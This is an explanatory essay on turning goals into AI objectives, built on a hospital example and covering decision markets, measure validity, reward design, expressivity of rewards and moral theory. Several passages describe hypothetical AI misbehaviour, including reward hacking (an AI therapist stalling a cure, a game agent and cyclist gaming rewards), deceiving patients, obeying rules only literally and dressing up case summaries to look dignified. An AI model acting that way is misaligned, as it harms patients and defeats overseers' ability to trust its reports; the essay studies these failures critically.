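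The hospital could use this method if the backers agreed on 30-day survival as the objective but disagreed about whether weekend surgery would improve it. It would open two markets in a contract that pays the survival rate in dollars, so that 98% survival pays $0.98. It would refund all trades in the first market if it did not introduce weekend surgery, and all trades in the second if it did. A price of $0.985 in the first market and $0.980 in the second would mean that traders expect five more survivors per thousand patients with weekend surgery, and the hospital would introduce it.

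Hanson argues that betting markets are good at collecting scattered knowledge, because people who know little either stay out or lose money. He points out that racetrack odds improve on experts' predictions, and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. These markets forecast events they didn't control, whereas market prices would determine the hospital's decision.

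In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that such prices measure correlation, not causation. Traders might think the managers would start weekend surgery only after hiring more nurses, who would reduce deaths anyway. The weekend contract would then trade at a high price even if weekend surgery had no effect on deaths.

The problem remains when prices make the decision. Dynomight describes two coins, with a contract on each that pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the trades on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if other people may find out which way it lands. The trader wins if it always lands heads and gets a refund if it always lands tails, because its price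 will collapse.

Bolton Bailey tried a version of this with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Until then, traders priced coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, the prices reflected the coins' real chances.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can be badly biased in these examples. He attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the timing just before each decision. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the market can include "wait" as an option. This is a good answer to the coin examples, but it requires the hospital's managers to know nothing relevant that the traders have not priced in.

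Traders may also have motives other than accuracy. A company that sells weekend staffing could buy the weekend contract to push up its price, and accept a loss on the bet to win the business. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists similar attacks on markets that are used to make decisions based on the price of a digital asset, and concludes that people still have to review the proposals. The backers might then also disagree about who the reviewers should be.

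The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate as cleanly as futarchy requires. Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* partly accommodates this concern by allowing "outcomes" to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. The hospital's measure could therefore subtract points whenever staff treat a patient against a valid refusal. Betting would not settle what makes a refusal valid, so the backers would still have to decide that themselves.

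### Agreement on the best of many options

Parties who agree about the facts and almost agree about outcomes can still diverge when an AI searches very many options. Suppose the doctor and the charity each rate every possible care plan. Their ratings have a correlation of 0.9, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI picks the charity's favourite plan, how much does the doctor lose compared with her own favourite?

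*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a formula for the expected value of the highest of n draws. For n = 100, it is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, the doctor's expected rating of any plan is 0.9 times the charity's, so she rates the charity's favourite at 2.26 on average. Her own favourite would average 2.51, so the charity's favourite is 0.25 standard deviations worse by her ratings.

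| Number of plans | Doctor's rating of her own favourite | Doctor's rating of the charity's favourite | Cost to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

In *Why the tails come apart*, Thrasymachus explains why the charity and the doctor have different favourite plans. Far more plans are very good by the charity's standards than are among the very best, so one of the very good plans is likely to do better on the things only the doctor cares about. Goodhart's law concerns a similar gap between a measure and a goal, but here both ratings are accurate and the parties want slightly different things.

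This problem is modest when the ratings are normally distributed. The doctor's loss from getting the charity's favourite plan instead of her own roughly doubles between 100 plans and a million, but her rating of the charity's favourite rises from 2.26 to 4.38, so she still gains from the larger search. If the AI instead maximises the average of the two ratings, a joint objective that Harsanyi's theorem allows, each party's loss among a million plans falls from 0.49 to about 0.12.

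Heavier tails, which make extreme ratings more common than the bell curve predicts, can make the loss much larger or much smaller, depending on what produces the extremes. If the extremes come from something both parties care about, such as whether a plan prevents nearly all deaths, the two will usually choose the same plan and the loss will shrink towards zero. A comment on Thrasymachus's essay describes a similar pattern in markets, where sectors move fairly independently in ordinary times but fall together in a crisis.

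If the extreme ratings come from something only one party cares about, the other party's loss can grow very large. Suppose one plan in 10,000 guarantees a chaplain at every deathbed. The charity adds 30 points for this, the doctor is indifferent to it, and their ratings otherwise match. The correlation between their ratings is about 0.96, higher than before. Among 100 plans, there is probably no chaplain plan, so the parties probably agree completely. Among a million plans, about 100 guarantee a chaplain, and the charity's favourite is the one of those that the doctor rates highest. She rates it at about 2.5, while her own favourite would score 4.86, so she loses about 2.4 standard deviations, nearly five times her loss in the normal case.

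*The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) applies the idea to ethics. Utilitarian and religious moralities have similar implications in everyday situations but very different ones in extreme situations, such as deciding what to do with an immensely powerful technology. Surveys of everyday cases can easily miss this difference. OpenAI's participants, for example, ranked only four responses at a time, which reveals little about whether they would agree on the best of a million.

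Averaging the ratings doesn't protect the doctor in the chaplain example. Half of the charity's 30 points is still far more than any difference between ordinary plans, so the AI chooses the same plan. The backers could limit how many points one party can add for a single feature, or have the AI search fewer plans. Either way, they would need to find out how strongly each of them feels about unusual plans before setting the weights.

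## From a goal to measurable variables and a formal objective

The three backers need a list of their aims before they can weigh them against one another. The American decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed a method for drawing up such a list. He asks people to work out what they care about before they look at any options. Most people start with the options and think about what they want only when they consider the pros and cons, which Keeney thinks is backwards.

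### Asking why each objective matters

Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of an oil pipeline. A company might start with the objective of following authorised safety procedures. Asked why that matters, its managers would answer that the procedures lead to better construction, which prevents accidents that kill people and damage the environment. The questions stop there, because people care about lives for their own sake. Keeney calls ends that people value for their own sake fundamental objectives, and the steps that lead to them means objectives.

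The company should score only the fundamental objectives when it compares plans. If it scored both safety procedures and the lives they save, it would count the same benefit twice, as would a hospital that scored both clot prevention and survival.

Keeney cites research in which people listed only about half of the values relevant to an important decision, and the ones they missed mattered to them about as much as the ones they listed. He therefore has people write a wish list, double its length, and then ask why they care about each item. He also questions each party separately, because people in a group tend to stay close to the first ideas they hear. A patient at the hospital might add "go home able to dress myself", which none of the backers had mentioned.

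The method also reveals reasons that the backers didn't have to state in order to agree. The insurer values survival as a means to lower cost, so by Keeney's rules cost belongs on the shared list, though the doctor and the charity may not want it there.

The backers could avoid this quarrel by agreeing to stop at survival. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision can be a means in another, so where to stop depends partly on the decision. But if the backers leave cost out of their objective, the AI will have no guidance on how much to spend to prevent a death.

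### Choosing a measure

Each fundamental objective then needs a measure, and it is easy to pick one just because the data exist. Keeney observes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who draft air pollution standards usually concentrate on parts per million of various pollutants. But the people affected care about health, visibility and jobs.

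Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, list five properties that a good measure should have. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, explain what each one requires. Survival to day 30 does well on some and badly on others:

| Property | What it requires | Survival to day 30 |
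|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A clear link between what happens and how the measure describes it | Good: a patient is either alive or dead |
| Comprehensive | Coverage of the full range of possible consequences | Poor: a patient at home and a patient on a ventilator score the same |
| Direct | A description of the consequences themselves, as far as possible | Fair: it counts deaths, but only early ones |
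| Operational | Information that people can obtain and use to make trade-offs | Good only if someone traces patients after discharge |
| Understandable | Figures whose meaning is clear to everyone involved | Good |

The hospital could cover more consequences with a constructed measure, a scale that analysts create for a particular decision. Franco and Montibeller describe a company choosing a factory site in Brazil that rated the supply of skilled labour with written labels, from wide availability down to having to train every new employee. The hospital could grade patients on day 30 from "at home and independent" down to "dead", with "on a ventilator" near the bottom. Franco and Montibeller usually prefer natural measures, such as deaths or dollars, because people already interpret them the same way. With a constructed scale, someone must also decide how much worse each grade is than the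 one above it.

### Whether 30-day deaths measure the right thing

Deaths are observable, but the backers also want to know how well the hospital's care protects patients, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend testing any measure of a construct for reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. It has construct validity if the results mean what people take them to mean.

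One example comes from US programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Many of the models that select patients for these programmes use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, so a model could predict cost accurately and still be wrong about need. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

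Thirty-day mortality is not very reliable as a measure at small hospitals. A hospital that performs 200 operations a year with a true death rate of 2% should expect four deaths a year. By chance, it may easily have two deaths one year and six the next, so its recorded rate triples even though its care hasn't changed. Qiu and colleagues also warn that mortality can be an imprecise measure at hospitals with few cases.

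Content validity, one part of validity, requires a measure to cover everything relevant in the construct. 30-day mortality falls short because it misses about half of the deaths in some kinds of cancer surgery. Mizushima and colleagues found that, among patients who died after removal of all or part of the stomach, leaks from the surgical join were more common in those who died after day 30 than in those who died earlier. An AI system that learned only from 30-day deaths would therefore underestimate the danger of leaks.

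Extending the window to 90 days would capture between 80% and 89% of the deaths in that study. However, a longer window can weaken discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not pick up things it isn't meant to measure. *Mortality in Dutch hospitals*, a study of heart attack and stroke patients, recommends examining deaths over longer periods, but cautions that deaths outside hospital or long after admission may reflect transfer and other policies more than the hospital's performance.

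*Sex Disparities After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting and Hospital Quality* ranks hospitals by 30-day mortality because earlier studies and national ratings use that measure, leading organisations endorse it, and some alternative ratings leave out 20% to 26% of hospitals. Apart from the endorsement, these reasons rest on precedent and convenience. They may be good enough for research, but Jacobs and Wallach also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, and an AI that optimises the mortality figure has more influence over it than a researcher who only reads it.

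AI developers also struggle with validity. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), computer scientists still mostly fail to define what their benchmarks are supposed to measure or to show that the benchmarks measure it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that AI can change the task itself. A trial may then measure only the part of the work that AI makes easier, or reward text that is merely fluent or long. If the hospital judged care by the quality of its discharge notes, an AI that wrote better notes would appear to have improved care.

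### Turning the variables into a reward function

Shi and Knox also begin by asking why, then go from measures to a formula. In their driving example, asking why a driver wants things like avoiding traffic and tolls leads to four fundamental objectives: less time, less cost, fewer collisions and less discomfort for passengers. They measure time as trip duration in seconds, for instance, and discomfort with a passenger satisfaction score.

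This can produce more variables than the reward needs, and measuring each one takes resources. Shi and Knox draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then look for the set of variables that takes the fewest resources to measure and still covers the ones the designer cares about. A variable is covered if it is in the set, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered.

Suppose distance and traffic are the only causes of both trip duration and fuel use. Measuring duration costs 1, fuel use 5, distance 1, and traffic 2. Measuring duration and fuel use costs 6 in total, while measuring distance and traffic costs 3, so the method selects distance and traffic. For larger diagrams, Shi and Knox treat each variable as a pipe whose capacity equals its measurement cost. They then find the set of pipes with the lowest total capacity that, when cut, stops all flow from the first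 causes to the required outcomes. Computers can solve this problem efficiently.

The set of variables that takes the least effort to measure in this example no longer contains anything the driver wanted for its own sake. That is safe only if the diagram includes every cause that matters, and this one leaves out speed. A car that crawled along a short, empty road would score well and arrive late. Choosing variables this way can therefore lead back from ends to means, reversing the direction of Keeney's questions. It can also undo another of Shi and Knox's recommendations, to use several different measures of a goal so that a system cannot easily game them all at once, because minimizing the measurement effort removes overlapping measures.

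The last step gives each remaining variable x a weight w and adds them up:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To find the weights, a program generates pairs of trips, and a person chooses the better trip in each pair. Suppose only time and money matter, and a minute is worth between $0 and $2 to the driver. The first question is whether the driver would rather pay $20 for a 30-minute trip or take a free 50-minute trip. If the driver would pay, a minute is worth more than $1 to them, so the next question tests $1.50. Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers it is less than two cents wide. With n variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR₀/ε), where R₀ is the size of the initial range and ε is the acceptable error.

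Because each question concerns only weights that are still possible, the answers can never contradict one another. This is convenient, but if a driver answers one question wrongly, the program discards the correct weights and no later answer will reveal the error. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so they don't show how well people would answer.

Answering these questions requires the value judgements that the backers had set aside. The hospital's program might ask whether one more death is worse than four more patients who never live independently again. The doctor and the charity agree that both are bad, but may give different answers. Keeney gives a similar example from the oil industry, asking whether it is worth $30 million to cut the annual chance that a platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Engineers can estimate the probabilities, but their estimates do not determine how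 much avoiding a disaster is worth.

Someone must also choose who answers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that when developers turn "alignment" into data, deciding which values matter means deciding whose values matter. The hospital could give respondents detailed guidelines, so that their answers express a single agreed view, or let them use their own judgement and record where they disagree. Kirk and colleagues want developers to say which approach they are using. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that people should debate values openly, because those most affected by a system may be unable to follow a debate in mathematics.

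### When a means becomes an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that rewarding a system for a useful step toward a goal can make it abandon the goal. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. An AI rewarded for each short success could keep asking for one-minute successes forever, because curing the patient would end the therapy and the rewards.

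The mathematical example has three states. The system starts in a common state, where the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the system reaches the means state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move to the end state, where the reward is a large number M. From the end state, it returns to the common state.

Let ε be 1/100 and M be 100. A system that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete a round and earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by raising the reward at the means from −1 to 5. Moving on then earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The system therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

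A designer can make this mistake without intending to reward the means. When people compare two short episodes, they often prefer the one that ends in a promising position. Common methods of learning a reward from such choices assume that people considered only what happened during the episodes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, such a method can learn the wrong quantity entirely, so that the learned reward for a state reflects the future reward people expect from it. In the example above, a mixture of 3% expected future reward and 97% true reward is enough to keep the system at the means. Shi and Knox's questions reduce this danger when they describe complete trips, because people then have less to anticipate.

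The theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, but something similar has happened in a video game. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, a system learned to play Montezuma's Revenge from a reward based on human feedback. It had to use a ladder to get to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The game had the two features that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous. The system could not revisit the real goal, because reaching it ended the game, but it could stay at a promising position for any length of time.

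Designers can reward progress more safely if they also penalise setbacks. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received rewards for riding towards its destination but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that designers can avoid this problem by giving each position a score and rewarding only the change in score, with an adjustment if later rewards count for less. The cyclist then gains nothing by circling, because it loses the reward for riding towards the destination when it rides away again.

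### Goals that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Even a designer who knows exactly what to aim for may find that no reward function expresses it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They considered three types of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible courses of events. For each type, they proved that some goals have no such reward function.

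Suppose a hospital has two wards and two equally good treatment protocols, A and B, and wants both wards to use the same one so that nurses can move between them. Each ward's reward depends only on its own protocol, and the total score is the sum of the two rewards. Suppose also that using A in both wards scores 10, and so does using B in both. The two mixed arrangements then score 20 between them, because they contain the same four ward rewards, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. No choice of ward rewards can make both mixed arrangements worse than the matching ones.

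The hospital can solve this by including the other ward's protocol in the description of the current state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, for finite environments, finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences a reward can express. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a condition about time. Under that condition, if two possible futures begin with the same step, that step may change the comparison between them only by shrinking the difference in their value by a fixed factor.

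Some ordinary goals break these rules. Suppose a hospital wants the cheapest plan with a risk of death of at most 1%. Plan A has a risk of 0.5%, and plan B is cheaper but has a risk of 1.5%, so the hospital prefers A. Then suppose a coin toss will decide whether patients get the chosen plan or a third plan with no risk. The overall risks fall to 0.25% and 0.75%, both within the limit, so the hospital prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom, because the third plan is the same whether the hospital chooses A or B. The hospital can still pursue its goal, but it has to state the limit as a constraint separate from the reward.

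### Goals about what happens always or eventually

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a formal language for describing sequences of events. It combines ordinary logical statements with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The hospital could require that every alarm is eventually followed by a nurse's visit. "Always eventually" means that something keeps happening without end, so if a nurse must always eventually check the emergency generator, every check must be followed by another.

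Software can convert such a formula into a simple machine that follows events and records what matters, such as whether a nurse still needs to respond to an alarm. Designers add the machine's memory to the state, much like telling each ward which protocol the other uses. They can then reward the system for meeting the requirement.

However, a system may be unable to learn such a goal reliably. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, in general, we can be confident that a learner will find a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials fixed in advance only if the formula's truth is settled within a fixed number of steps.

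Suppose the goal is for a patient to eventually leave hospital. One of two treatments gives the patient a one-in-a-million chance of leaving each day, and the other gives no chance. Given unlimited time, the first treatment is certain to succeed and the second never will. But in a trial of 1,000 days, the patient will almost certainly not leave under either treatment, so the learner can only guess which is which. A longer trial does not solve the problem in general, because the daily chance could be even smaller.

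With a deadline of 30 days, the better treatment succeeds only about 30 times in a million, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. The 30-day limit therefore makes the objective easier to learn, even though it causes problems as a measure of surgical quality. A designer who wants to keep "eventually" in the objective needs to know something more, such as a minimum for any nonzero daily chance of success.

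### Safety specifications and world models

Another approach is to prove, before a system acts, that it will behave acceptably. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components of this approach. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

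For the hospital, the world model might give the probability of each reaction to each dose of a drug. The specification might require each patient's risk of a fatal overdose to stay below one in a million. If the world model omits a rare allergy, a patient can die even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want world models to account for their own uncertainty. Someone must also define harm in terms of the model's variables and, like the designers of a reward function, could leave things out.

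Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue the idea, with Dalrymple as director. AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, which helps with verification but does not supply an accurate model of the world. As of 2026, the approach is still a research agenda for general-purpose AI. Proofs are already practical for some software, because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than they can describe a patient. For example, a hospital could put a small program between the AI and the drug pumps, with a proof that the program never passes on a dose above the limit a doctor has set.

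## Whether descriptions of outcomes can capture values

Suppose the hospital's AI finds that confused patients sometimes pull out their breathing tubes after surgery, and that a few die. It recommends tying every confused patient's wrists to the bed. Deaths fall from 20 per thousand operations to 18, but the nurses find the practice undignified. The backers agree and subtract points from the reward for each hour a patient spends tied up. The AI then recommends heavy sedation, which leaves patients just as helpless, and the backers subtract points for sedation too.

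The backers then hear from a patient who became confused after an earlier operation. Before his latest operation, he asked the staff to tie his wrists if it happened again, because he would find tearing at his own tubes more undignified than being tied. The backers can add an exception for him and keep correcting the list, but philosophers disagree about whether any such list could be complete.

### Concepts that describe and evaluate

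Philosophers call "dignified", "cruel" and "fair" thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that using one seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. For example, calling a nurse cruel criticises her and gives some idea of what she did. "Bad" is a thin concept because calling her bad only criticises her.

If the descriptive part of a thick concept could be separated from the evaluative part, the hospital could put only the descriptive part in its objective. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the simplest version of this idea, in which an action is tactful if it has some descriptive feature T and is good because it has T. Critics reply that an outsider could then learn to pick out tactful actions just by looking for T, without caring about what tact is for. They find this implausible because people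 seem to need some grasp of why tact matters before they can recognise new examples of it.

John McDowell made a more general argument in 1981. He accepted that two cases cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If two patients are in exactly the same circumstances and receive exactly the same care, the hospital cannot have respected one patient's dignity and violated the other's. But it doesn't follow that all the cases in which a hospital respects a patient's dignity share a feature that can be described without evaluative words. Philosophers call the claim that there is no such shared feature "shapelessness".

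Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. People who know the tradition see an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as pious or what other acts would count.

Jonathan Dancy and other particularists add that the same feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. Keeping a promise is usually right, but not if the promise was to do something immoral. A reward that adds up weighted variables cannot represent this directly, because it gives an hour of restraint the same weight for every patient. The hospital can add a variable for restraint that the patient requested, but it will then need another for patients who requested restraint and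 now seem to be resisting it.

### The reply that there must be a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that people learn a moral concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They think this would be inexplicable if the examples had nothing in common, so there must be a pattern, even if it is very complicated and nobody can state it.

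They also point out that moral judgements depend strongly on descriptive facts. We may think an action wrong because it broke a promise, then right once we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and then wrong again if many more people died as a result. We also expect people to explain why they judge similar cases differently. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural, for example, should be able to say why spectacles are acceptable.

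Tsu finds the argument from learning unconvincing because people might learn concepts in other ways. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people identified a robin as a bird faster than they identified a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than look for something all birds share. Tsu also mentions that people use the word "jade" consistently, even though it covers two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions. These examples show that people can learn a concept without a single underlying pattern, but they don't show that moral concepts lack one.

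In one sense, a pattern is easy to find. Suppose that whether care is dignified depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the patient and the treatment. Someone could in principle label each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations "dignified" or "undignified", which would give a complete description. Tsu considers patterns of this kind too trivial for anyone to deny. The labels would also have to come from someone who already understood dignity.

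Even if shapelessness is true, it may not be special to values. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that many ordinary terms may be shapeless in the same way. For example, perhaps nobody can say what all pains have in common without using psychological terms, but doctors still measure pain by asking patients to rate it.

### What the dispute means for a written measure

If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a correct descriptive measure of dignity exists, but the hospital may never be able to write it down. If McDowell is right, there may be no such measure, and any list short enough to write will get some cases wrong. Either way, the backers should expect their list of restraints and sedatives to fail in some cases, so they can decide how much to rely on it without settling the philosophical question.

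They also don't need a measure that works in every possible case. A list that classifies 99% of ordinary cases correctly may be good enough for an annual report on the hospital. It is less safe as an objective, because an AI that searches for ways to raise its score may recommend care, such as heavy sedation, that was rare when the backers wrote the list.

Supporters of outcome-based objectives could instead keep an evaluative word such as "dignified" in the objective. A panel of nurses and former patients could read about each patient's care and rate how dignified it was, and the reward could include that rating. The objective would still be outcome-based, since it would score what happened to the patient. McDowell's argument doesn't count against this approach, because the panel members understand dignity and can apply the concept to new cases.

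Roberts describes a more flexible analysis of thick concepts that suggests how to brief such a panel. On this analysis, "tactful" indicates what sort of features matter, such as concern for other people's feelings, but we need moral judgement to decide which of these features make an action good. The hospital could likewise tell the panel to consider privacy, helplessness and the patient's own wishes, without giving each a fixed weight. The panel's ratings would cost more than counting hours of restraint, and its members could disagree or make mistakes. An AI that wrote the case summaries could also learn to make the care sound dignified even when it wasn't.

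### Values about how a result comes about

Some values concern how people achieve a result. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant. He gets the table, but the assistant may have bribed the staff or threatened the shift manager. Baum calls getting the table a success in outcome alignment and threatening the manager a failure in execution alignment. Even if Peter approved of the threat, other people could object to it.

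The hospital's AI could similarly reduce deaths by deceiving patients. Suppose it exaggerates the danger of refusing further treatment, so fewer patients refuse and more survive to day 30. The patients may be grateful, but they never gave informed consent.

One way to prevent this is to restrict what the AI may do. Deontological theories hold that some actions are wrong whatever their results, and *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes these theories as constraints on the available actions or policies. The hospital would tell the AI to maximise survival using only plans that involve no deception.

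The other way is to count the deception as part of the outcome, which philosophers call consequentialising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, an outcome can cover everything that would be true if someone performed the action, including the action itself. An outcome in which the AI deceives a patient can then score lower than one in which it is honest, even if the same patients survive.

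Capturing the value of honesty takes more than a fixed penalty for every lie. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each lie that anyone in the hospital tells, including the AI, and the AI can stop two surgeons from lying to their patients by lying to one patient itself. Its lie lowers the reward by 1 but prevents a drop of 2, so it lies. Most people think it would be wrong for a person to break a promise just to stop two others from breaking theirs. To apply the same judgement to lying, the reward has to count only the AI's own lies. But then the AI loses nothing by persuading a nurse to lie for it, unless the designers count such lies as the AI's own.

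The designers also have to choose the size of the penalty. If the AI loses 1,000 points for a death and 10 for a lie, it will lie whenever this lowers a patient's risk of death by more than one percentage point. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents an absolute ban on lying by having each agent treat its own lies as infinitely bad. This fails when the AI is unsure whether a plan will involve a lie. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of a lie and a plan that is certain to involve one both have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the AI cannot tell which is better.

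*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests limiting how much reward the AI can earn from its main task. Suppose the hospital's AI earns one point for each percentage point of survival, up to a maximum of 100, and loses 1,000 points if it violates a patient's rights. It will never accept more than a 10% chance of a violation, because the expected penalty would then exceed the 100 points it can earn. To raise survival from 98% to 99%, it will accept at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk. This compromise is workable, but the AI still trades rights against survival.

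*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) recommends a constraint instead, at least for honesty. It warns that a system rewarded for good outcomes will learn that deceiving people for their own benefit can work. If honesty is a constraint, deceptive plans are not among the AI's options, so it does not weigh a deception against the good it would do. The paper concedes that the constraint will not be absolute in practice, since the institutions that use AI decide how much spin they tolerate.

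How well a constraint works also depends on its wording. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* warns that an AI may look for the nearest plan that obeys a constraint literally but not in spirit. If the hospital bans false statements, the AI could tell a hesitant patient that nine in ten people surveyed after the operation were glad they had it, without mentioning that the survey left out those who died. To rule this out, the hospital would have to prohibit the AI from misleading patients, and it would again need people to judge what counts as misleading.

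### What consequentialising costs

Philosophers usually ask whether a consequentialised theory gives the right verdicts and whether it gives them for the right reasons. Christopher Howard objects that such a theory explains the wrongness of killing by the killer's preference for clean hands rather than by the victim's value. A designer who only wants the AI to behave well can accept a poor explanation if the verdicts are right.

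However, a designer has to be able to observe the outcome. Survival is easy to check with the right records, but to find out whether a patient gave valid consent, an assessor has to know what the AI told her, what she understood, and whether anyone pressured her. A signed form doesn't show whether she understood it. The broader the outcome, the less of it appears in the hospital's records, so consequentialising gives up much of the observability that made outcomes attractive as objectives.

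The hospital could record the AI's conversations and have people review a sample. If they review one in twenty and detect every lie in those, a 10-point penalty lowers the AI's score by an average of only 0.5 points per lie. The hospital would have to raise the penalty to 200 points to bring the average back to 10. No increase would deter lies that reviewers cannot recognise, such as a false claim about a risk that only the AI has calculated.

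A constraint on deception is no easier to check than a penalty for it, because someone still has to find out whether the AI deceived anyone. The constraint's advantage is that no gain in survival, however large, can justify breaking it.

Some moral views cannot be turned into a reward function. Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that several kinds of moral theory resist consequentialising, including those that allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong. If a hospital has promised its last intensive care bed to each of two patients, a nurse might think it wrong to turn away either one. But a reward function gives at least one option the highest score and treats it as fully acceptable. Some philosophers suggest a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other option, but ordinary numerical scores cannot represent such a ranking. This hardly matters for choosing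 who gets the bed, but the reward doesn't show that the hospital owes the other patient an apology.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that its stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on, rather than aim to satisfy the preferences of one person or of everyone combined. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

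Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people cannot always put their values on a single scale. Suppose a doctor cannot say whether plan X, which has fewer deaths, is better than plan Y, which has less restraint. If she thought the plans exactly equal, saving one more life under X would make it better. But she may still be unable to choose, which would show that she doesn't consider them equal. A single reward number cannot represent her view, because it makes one plan better or the two exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as ranges. If the doctor values X at between 60 and 80 and Y at between 65 and 75, adding a point to X still doesn't settle which plan is better.

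They still think learned reward functions can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. Surgical planning is probably too broad. The hospital could instead give its AI duties like those of a good ward manager, who tries to prevent deaths but also tells patients the truth, respects valid refusals, and doesn't favor patients who are cheaper to treat when assigning beds.

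This approach fits consent and honesty better than a count of deaths does, because people already judge professionals by how they work. But "respect valid refusals" is no clearer than the original objective about whether a heavily medicated patient's refusal is valid. Established professions use training, case histories and disciplinary hearings to settle such questions, all of which a new kind of AI system lacks at first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim its arguments are decisive.

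### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also rejects preferences as a target. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and a record of the choice does not show which. The paper is almost as critical of written principles, including the published guidance that AI developers use. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas.

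The proposed "thick models of value" specify what kind of thing a value is without specifying which values people should have. A model might exclude anything, such as wealth, that a person wants only as a means to something else. It might also require a value to guide some real practice or improve on an earlier value. The main working example is the moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built.

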